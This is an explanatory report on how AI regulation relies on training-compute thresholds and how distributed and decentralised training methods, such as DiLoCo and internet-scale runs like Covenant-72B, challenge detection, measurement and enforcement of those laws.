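# Monitoring AI development outside large, centralised training runs

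## Why AI monitoring is built around large training runs

Governments that want to know who is building advanced AI mostly track how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have each set a threshold in law, and a developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties. A US presidential order did the same until it was revoked in January 2025. These rules are based on the assumption that one company trains one very large model in one data centre or a few, but some developers already work differently.

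### What a training run is and how to count it

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, which lasts days to months, computers adjust these parameters using data. For a language model, the data is mostly text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts the next token, and the computers measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run does this for trillions of tokens.

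Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 operations. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4.

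Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.6 trillion).

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. A developer can calculate this figure before the run begins because it chooses N and D, but an outsider can do so only if the developer discloses them.

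The other way to count is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large run typically gets about 40% of that. At that rate, the Llama run comes to about 26 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 16,000 H100s, roughly the number Meta used. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends somewhat on the precision at which speed is measured, so two careful estimates of the same data centre can differ.

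Totals and rates of computation are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", but the figure is a total. Reaching that many operations per second would take about a hundred billion H100s.

### Why regulators chose compute

AI monitoring is built around large training runs partly because the general performance of large models has improved fairly predictably as developers have applied more compute. If the most capable models also have the largest training runs, regulators can use a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply) to identify them before anyone has tested them.

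The other reason is practical, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states it most fully. The paper compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds compute easier to govern than any of them because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms lack this property because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict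 the RSA encryption algorithm.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. The chips also come from few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

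Regulators in most industries concentrate on the finished product, but Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should watch AI training because rules on use would come too late for the worst risks. Running a copy of a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, particularly after a theft or a public release. Some harms could also arise inside the developer's own offices before any release. This argument seems right, but it supports paying attention to development more than it supports any particular FLOP threshold. The paper also lists small, specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the things that compute rules would miss.

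### The laws and their thresholds

The 10^26 compute threshold entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a sceptical essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the threshold as a plausible first draft whose basic purpose was to get four leading developers talking to the federal government. A California bill, SB 1047, used the same number but was vetoed. The state's later law, SB 53, kept it.

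The order also had a threshold for clusters of linked computing hardware, which applied whether or not anyone was training a large model on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the threshold as a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 16-bit precision, that capacity is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

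The EU set its threshold ten times lower. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular model, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

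The table sets out the main duties of each rule as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and when | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will | Applies since 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The developer publishes a transparency report by the time of release, and reports critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
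| New York RAISE Act | Same count as California | Large developers file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years; developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | The developer files safety documents within three months of determining that the model qualifies, and reports incidents within 24 hours | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | Eichen |
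| US Executive Order 14110 | Model: above 10^26 operations. Cluster: above 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | Developers and companies with such clusters reported to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | Ansari |

The laws differ most in when a government first learns of a model. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notice period can start when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold. Since a developer can calculate 6ND in advance, notice may be due before training has finished. California has no equivalent. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the first document required about a specific model is the transparency report, which the developer must publish only when it releases the model to others. A company that trains a model above 10^26 and keeps it for internal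 use need not publish one. If it is a "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, it must still publish its general safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's law copies most of this and adds registration. Under the amended bill on the New York State Senate website, a large developer's disclosure statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The bill does not require the statement to include training compute, although the state office that runs the scheme may ask for more information. Universities doing academic research are exempt. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety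 Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Laws of this type face some federal resistance. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

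South Korea's rule applies only to systems that reach 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and threaten broad, serious effects on life, safety or basic rights, according to 김 (2026) in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. Reaching the compute threshold alone is not enough. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000. 김 also reports that Australia has announced plans for a law with independent assessments and incident reports, but has not yet decided which models it will cover.

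The case for monitoring compute rests on the properties of chips, which can be detected, can be withheld from users and have a concentrated supply. But none of the four surviving laws sets a threshold for computing clusters. They count the operations that went into a model, and the best record of those is the developer's own. Ansari found that the EU's rules, the former US order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute figures or detecting unreported runs.

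### Four assumptions

Beneath these rules lie four assumptions. All of them were reasonable descriptions of how the largest models came about in 2023.

The laws assume that a model has one training run, or at least one traceable history, to which a regulator can assign a compute total. California and New York add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total for the original run. This works well when a single company carries out every stage. A company's obligations are less clear when it modifies a model that someone else trained, because it may not know how much compute the original training used.

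Monitoring schemes also assume that a training run happens in only a few places. This assumption is hardly visible in the legal texts, since a developer that spreads a 10^25 FLOP run over five sites has the same duty to report as one that uses a single site. But location affects whether anybody else would notice the run. A very large data centre needs permits and as much power as a town, and its owner knows who is renting it. This gives officials some reason to ask questions when no report arrives.

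Third, the laws assume that there is a developer who can be held responsible. The EU's duties fall on a "provider", Korea's on the developer who trained the system, and California's on a "person" who has trained a frontier model or started to. New York defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could in principle cover a loose collective, but someone would still have to add up the compute, sign the disclosure and pay the fine.

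Finally, the rules assume that compute tracks capability, though no legislature treated the link as exact. The EU made its threshold a rebuttable presumption, and Korea added two further conditions. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that initially covers a handful of models will cover many more within a few years unless it is raised. The EU and California have both provided for revising their thresholds. The more serious worry is that developers will get dangerous capabilities from training runs well below the threshold.

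### Distributed and decentralised training

A training run can differ from the single-site model by using chips in several places or by dividing control of them among several parties. These differences challenge different assumptions, and writers on policy often confuse them. Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run that divides work among several chips, which now describes every large run. Hyperdimensional's essay uses "decentralized training" for a run that one company spreads over several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes clearer terms, based on how many places the chips are in and who controls them.

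Distributed training here means training across several physically distant pools of compute, coordinated by a central organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances. Developers do this mainly to get enough electricity. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, which is easier to find across several places than in one.

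Decentralised training uses computers provided by a community of contributors and aims to do without a central coordinating body. Kryś and colleagues note that no project had become fully decentralised as of 2025, so in practice the term covers training on many parties' computers with little or no central control. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Both approaches rely on low-communication methods, which let distant computers train one model while exchanging little data.

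For a regulator, the main difference is whether a developer remains to answer questions. When OpenAI spreads a run over several sites, the assumption that training happens in few places weakens, but the regulator can still question OpenAI, which has records, revenue and a legal address. A fully decentralised run would also lack the responsible developer on whom every duty in the table falls.

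## How a model is trained on computers far apart

In ordinary training, every chip works from the same version of the model. Engineers split each batch of data among groups of chips, a method called data parallelism. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update before the next batch begins. Developers want all their chips in one building mainly because a large run exchanges hundreds of billions of numbers at every update and makes hundreds of thousands of updates.

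Home internet connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that went through about 235,000 updates. Suppose that each number takes 32 bits, that it has to travel once out and once back, and that the connection carries 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. The time for one update is then

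(2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits) ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. The full run would take about 5,000 years. On the same connection, ten minutes is enough to synchronise a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Developers can get around this by synchronising less often, compressing what they send, or giving each machine part of the model instead of a full copy. The largest runs over the internet combine these methods.

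### Synchronising less often

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ_start. Each site m trains alone on its own data for H steps, known as inner steps, and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_m.
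2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result, Δ_m = θ_start − θ_m, is a pseudo-gradient. The outer update in step 4 treats it as a gradient, although it sums up H steps of training instead of one.
3. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of sites.
4. An outer update moves the starting parameters by the average: θ_new = θ_start − αΔ, where α is a step size. Every site begins the next round from θ_new.

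For example, a parameter might start at 1.00, and the inner steps might move it to 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. The pseudo-gradients are then 0.10 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. With α = 1, the new value is 0.93, which is the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo adds momentum to this, so the outer update also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds, and a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that adding momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

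Sites that synchronise every 500 steps send one five-hundredth as much data as sites that synchronise at every step. The original DiLoCo experiments synchronised this rarely with only a small loss of quality. Some loss is expected because the copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations, when no site's updates take account of what the other sites have learned from their data.

The loss of efficiency grows with the number of sites. Drawing on later experiments, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the pattern to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six, but this is far beyond the eight sites measured. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) found in simulations that extra sites made only a trivial difference to the compute required, unless there were many of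 them with little memory and slow connections. It also notes that nobody knows the overhead at the scale of the largest models. Under either analysis, a company with a handful of large sites would need modestly more compute, while a network of thousands of home computers could need much more. The wasted operations also count towards a compute threshold, so a widely spread run would reach the threshold with a weaker model.

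### Removing the wait

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the sites still send the whole model at once at the end of each round and wait for the result. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different points in the round. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that combining DiLoCo, this streaming method and 4-bit compression reduces bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

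Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to stay synchronised, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets each site (a "learner") train without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, keeps the master copy of the model. For each fragment of the model, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, which was one in most of the experiments. It then allows a short grace period for others, averages what has arrived and sends back the result. Learners that have processed more data since the last update get more weight. A learner that fails misses some updates and picks up the current parameters when it returns.

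Douillard and colleagues simulated hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails about once a year, there is a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Under these conditions, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even with software that drops failed chips and carries on. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reached 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 69.7% for ordinary training with the same failures. The real hardware was on the order of a thousand chips, and the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the result for a million chips is a projection. The researchers also found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

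Internet connections also slow down without warning. *SPICE* (2026) describes a training method for such conditions. Over capped connections, the method achieved up to 6% lower error than ordinary training in the same time. The test used eight chips and a model of 134 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large runs.

### Compressing the updates

The other way to reduce traffic is to shrink each pseudo-gradient before sending it. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1, for instance, used 8 bits instead of 32. Sparsification sends only the largest changes.

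Both methods throw away information, and error feedback is a way to recover most of it. Each participant keeps a running record, e, of everything it has not yet sent. In each round it does the following:

u = βe + Δ

sent = compress(u)

e_next = u − sent

Here Δ is the new pseudo-gradient and β, a number slightly below 1, makes old leftovers fade. Suppose β is 0.95, one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round, and only values above 0.8 are large enough to send. In the first round the participant sends nothing for this parameter and keeps 0.3. In the second round u is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, which is still too small. In the third round u reaches about 0.86, so the participant sends it. Small but persistent changes are therefore still sent, but later.

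SparseLoCo combines all of this with DiLoCo's rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run to use it, which the company Covenant AI published in March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and at the time it was the largest collaborative training run over the internet.

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 30 inner steps and then compressed their pseudo-gradients in blocks of 4,096 values. From each block they sent the 64 largest. A sent value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position in the block (2^12 = 4,096), for a total of 14. The comparison with an uncompressed block is

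(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

For the whole model, this reduces each participant's upload from 288 to about 2 gigabytes per round. A cleverer encoding could have cut the position to about 7.4 bits, but the team found that it took too much extra computation.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, which trained a model one-seventh the size, the chips were busy about 82% of the time, because participants computed for 38 minutes and then spent more than 8 minutes synchronising. Covenant-72B's total training compute, by the 6ND formula, was about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

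The run was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a faster successor to the H100. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 16.9 per round and a maximum of 20. Nobody vetted them, so the organisers needed a defence against useless or malicious contributions. A program called a validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the error on a small sample of data went down. It also compared the improvement on that participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant that had copied someone else's work would tend to do no better on its own data, and the validator marked it down. Rewards came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to contribute computing. The participants exchanged updates through storage they rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Although the participants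 could be strangers, the run still depended on the company that designed it, the validator that chose whose work counted, and Cloudflare's storage.

The table compares the finished model with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in conventional clusters. Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter project by Nous Research, another startup in the field. The scores are from Lidin and colleagues, and the compute figures use the 6ND formula. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of a passage. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

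| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
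| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, with a little over half the compute. This is good evidence that training over the internet need not ruin a model of this size, but weak evidence that such runs are close to the frontier. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B, and a year later released Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 45 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the two models trained on different data. Covenant-72B's training included a final stage of instructions, code and mathematics, and better data alone can make up for fewer tokens. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences in the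 scores to data and training recipes.

### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to hold the full model, which rules out nearly all home computers. The alternative is pipeline parallelism. A language model consists of layers that process text one after another, so engineers can split it into stages and put each stage on a different machine. The first machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate results, known as activations, to the second. This continues until the last machine, which measures the error. Correction signals then travel back along the chain, and each machine uses them to update its own layers.

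This is difficult because the machines exchange data for every small batch, many times per update. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AGORA* that the activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens in their model come to 671 megabits. Over a connection of 200 megabits per second, sending them takes more than three seconds at every boundary between stages.

The designers build the compression into the model. An activation has 5,120 numbers per token, but they restrict what each layer can add so that the activations vary along a much smaller number of directions. The sender transmits only the position along those directions, and the receiver reconstructs the full activation exactly. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. Epoch AI points out that slow connections also hold back pipeline parallelism less as models grow, because widening a model raises the data exchanged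 in proportion to the width but raises the computing in proportion to its square.

Avraham and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research used their system, Agora (unrelated to the AGORA collection of AI laws cited earlier), to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. They split the model into seven stages, and several machines ran copies of each. To keep the copies of a stage roughly the same, the machines averaged a small random sample of their parameters from time to time, in the background. Over the 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

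This was in some ways a more impressive test than Covenant-72B, since the machines were ordinary and unreliable, but it used only about a fifteenth of the compute. The run also still had some central control. Pluralis ran the first and last stages only on its own machines and kept four machines in each of the others. Its admission server checked the hardware and software of every new machine and assigned it to a stage. Avraham and colleagues stress that no single party holds the full model in such a system. In this run, however, Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and its own services saved copies during training, so it could have assembled the full model.

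Orion-100B, another pipeline run, had 100 billion parameters in 16 stages. The company Macrocosmos announced it in June 2026, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as the largest distributed training run over the open internet. It used three copies of each stage on 48 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre. But it stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed about four years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B did. In this report's terms, Orion-100B was distributed training but not decentralised. Macrocosmos rented all the chips, which were in five data centres in the United States, although the announcement describes the infrastructure as globally distributed.

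Orion-100B shows that the method works mechanically at 100 billion parameters, and Cruz openly calls it a demonstration. The article's economic argument for splitting models is more interesting. A participant in Covenant-72B needed equipment that rents for about $50 an hour, while one in Orion-100B needed a single chip at $1.25 an hour. A network in which each participant holds a full copy also can't train a model too large for its smallest participant, whereas a pipeline can train larger models by adding stages. Macrocosmos sells this approach, so it has an interest in the argument, but the memory limit is real. Splitting a model also makes the engineering much more complicated. The company's first attempt, a 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks by participants.

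### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

The methods above apply to the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across distant computers. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

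Most of the computing time goes into generating the attempts. A machine that does this needs a recent copy of the model but does not have to exchange gradients with other machines. It sends back text, which uses very little bandwidth. The machines that adjust the parameters can stay together in one place.

Each new version of the model is a large file that still has to reach all the generating machines. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these machines keep using an old version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised run of this kind as of December 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines to generate attempts. The run discarded problems on which all the attempts scored the same, since the model can't learn from these. That raised the share of work that went into generation, and the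 contributed machines used four times as much compute as the central training machines.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had trained and released. The participants therefore added new abilities without performing or paying for the original training run, which makes it harder to assign the result a single compute total. Training in one location is still more convenient, however, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

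### Companies linking their own sites

A company that connects its own data centres has a much easier task than a network of volunteers, because it can lay or lease fibre-optic cable, use identical chips and trust every machine. With good enough links, it may hardly need low-communication methods. NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. The test used 3,072 chips, about half at each site, and software that sent data between the sites at the same time as data within them. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own product on a fairly small cluster, but 1,000 kilometres is far enough to put the two halves of a training run in different countries.

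Sites that are closer together can also relieve the pressure on electricity supply. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres, reports that Google is connecting a group of its sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with high-bandwidth fibre. Three of the sites are about 15 miles from each other and another is about 50 miles away. They can work as one large cluster, even though a power company or planning office sees several separate buildings.

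How far companies will go in spreading training across distant sites depends on how hard it becomes to power a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could run a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build individual sites of several gigawatts first. This seems plausible because a single site is simpler to operate as long as enough power is available.

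Google also wants to use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Douillard and colleagues tried adding spare chips to a run for part of the time, as if the chips were free only at night. They started with four learners and went up to 16 at intervals, keeping total compute fixed. Training time fell to 62% of what it had been, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. In another test they mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and the resulting model was no worse than one trained with every learner waiting for the rest. These were small models of 2 billion parameters. If the method works as well at full scale, a large run could use different buildings and chips from one hour to the next, and the hardware in use at any moment would be a poor guide to the run's total compute.

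### How far decentralised runs could grow

Companies can already train the largest models across more than one of their own sites. It is unclear whether networks of independent contributors can train models of nearly that size. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the compute used for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier runs after about five and a half years, in 2031.

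There are reasons to doubt that they will continue. The early projects were tiny, and growth is easiest from a tiny base. Covenant-72B, trained about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used eight times as much compute, or around fivefold growth a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that pace compute for such runs would grow only as fast as at the frontier, so the gap would not close.

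Bandwidth is probably not the binding limit. Epoch AI estimates that heavier compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's participants to train a model eight times larger over the same connections. Because a larger model also needs proportionally more data, training it would take about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with computing could add another factor of four. Many of these techniques had not been tried together at scale when Epoch AI wrote, but Covenant-72B has since borne out part of the estimate. The model was 7.2 times larger than INTELLECT-1, and its training run spent a smaller share of time waiting. It used far less than 64 times the compute because it was trained on about the same number of tokens. Training on more tokens would have required more chips or more time.

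The supply of chips is the harder constraint. The most powerful decentralised network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, delivered about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, some 300 times less than a leading data centre. Plenty of hardware exists outside the leading data centres, but its owners would have to be willing to lend it or rent it out. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the largest single site held less than 2% of them.

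Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how much computing power a decentralised network could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. The Bitcoin network, whose operators earn money for taking part, has about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so Epoch AI uses the network only to gauge how much money a well-designed reward can attract. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The two precedents suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their training runs, which could also last longer, could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000.

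The range is wide because nobody knows whether contributors would behave more like volunteers or Bitcoin investors. Epoch AI says this range allows three to six more years of growth at the current rate. That looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would then be about 20 times behind it. This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. Epoch AI also expects the leading companies to avoid training over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

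Quality losses would widen the gap a little further, though they look modest at the scale of INTELLECT-1. That model is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B was trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute at about the same time. The absolute size of decentralised runs may matter more to a regulator than how far they trail the frontier, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's range would take them past the EU's threshold.

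## Which legal duties and controls fail when a run is spread out

If a decentralised run passes a compute threshold, the law applies to it as to any other run, but enforcement may be much harder. A regulator has to find out that the run exists, establish how much compute it uses, identify someone responsible for it and, in an emergency, stop it. Spreading a run over one company's own sites makes detection somewhat harder but has little effect on the other three tasks. All four can become difficult when many parties contribute, although the runs completed so far have been easier to oversee than expected in theory.

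### Detecting a run

In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing from them. Heim and Pilz add that each site would still be too big to keep secret, and that linking the sites would require large, visible fibre-optic construction.

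The point about fibre is the weakest of these because a low-communication run does not necessarily need new cables. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, used ordinary internet connections. The point about ownership is stronger because low-communication methods do not reduce the number of chips a run needs.

A run spread across many contributors may have no large site or customer to notice. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a regulator could look at how much data a pool of computers exchanges and with which internet addresses. But low-communication methods produce little of this traffic, and each cloud company sees only its own share.

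Runs that accept strangers have been easy to find because they have to recruit. Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, and everyone on the network could see where each participant stored its updates. A regulator could have found the run just by reading the project's announcements. A closed group of contributors would not need publicity, so these early projects are little evidence of whether a regulator would notice a private run.

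### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring as dividing a training run into smaller workloads at different cloud companies to avoid government oversight. If three companies each hosted a third of a run, each part could stay below a reporting threshold, and none of the companies would have anything to report. The equivalent in banking is breaking a large sum of cash into smaller deposits to avoid the reports that American banks must make on cash transactions above $10,000. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

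The parallel fits rules for data centres and cloud companies better than laws on developers. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required data centres to identify customers who used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. The US Commerce Department proposed similar customer checks in 2024. Hyperdimensional objects that if such checks start at a compute threshold, customers will know how much compute they can use at any one facility without being checked.

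The laws on developers, by contrast, count a model's total compute across all sites, so a developer that uses structuring must still report. But structuring removes outside evidence that could expose a developer who fails to report. This matters a good deal because Ansari found that independent checks are lacking.

Compute structuring is harder to carry out than financial structuring because the parts of a training run, unlike separate bank deposits, must keep exchanging updates, which reduces efficiency. It is also harder to police. American banks must report large deposits and suspicious patterns of smaller ones, but a cloud company that sees only one part of a run may find nothing suspicious in it. Kryś and colleagues think that detection would require cloud companies to share information, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

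### Measuring the compute

A company with several sites can add up its own records, and the EU's rules for estimating and reporting training compute don't depend on where the chips are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must report it to two significant figures and explain the method. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. It must include compute spent on generating synthetic training data, including data later discarded, but not failed experiments or evaluations.

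Counting chips works less well for an open run. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active in Covenant-72B than the run needed, so that a spare could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. A hardware count would include the spares' work, while the 6ND formula would exclude it if D covers only the tokens used to produce accepted updates.

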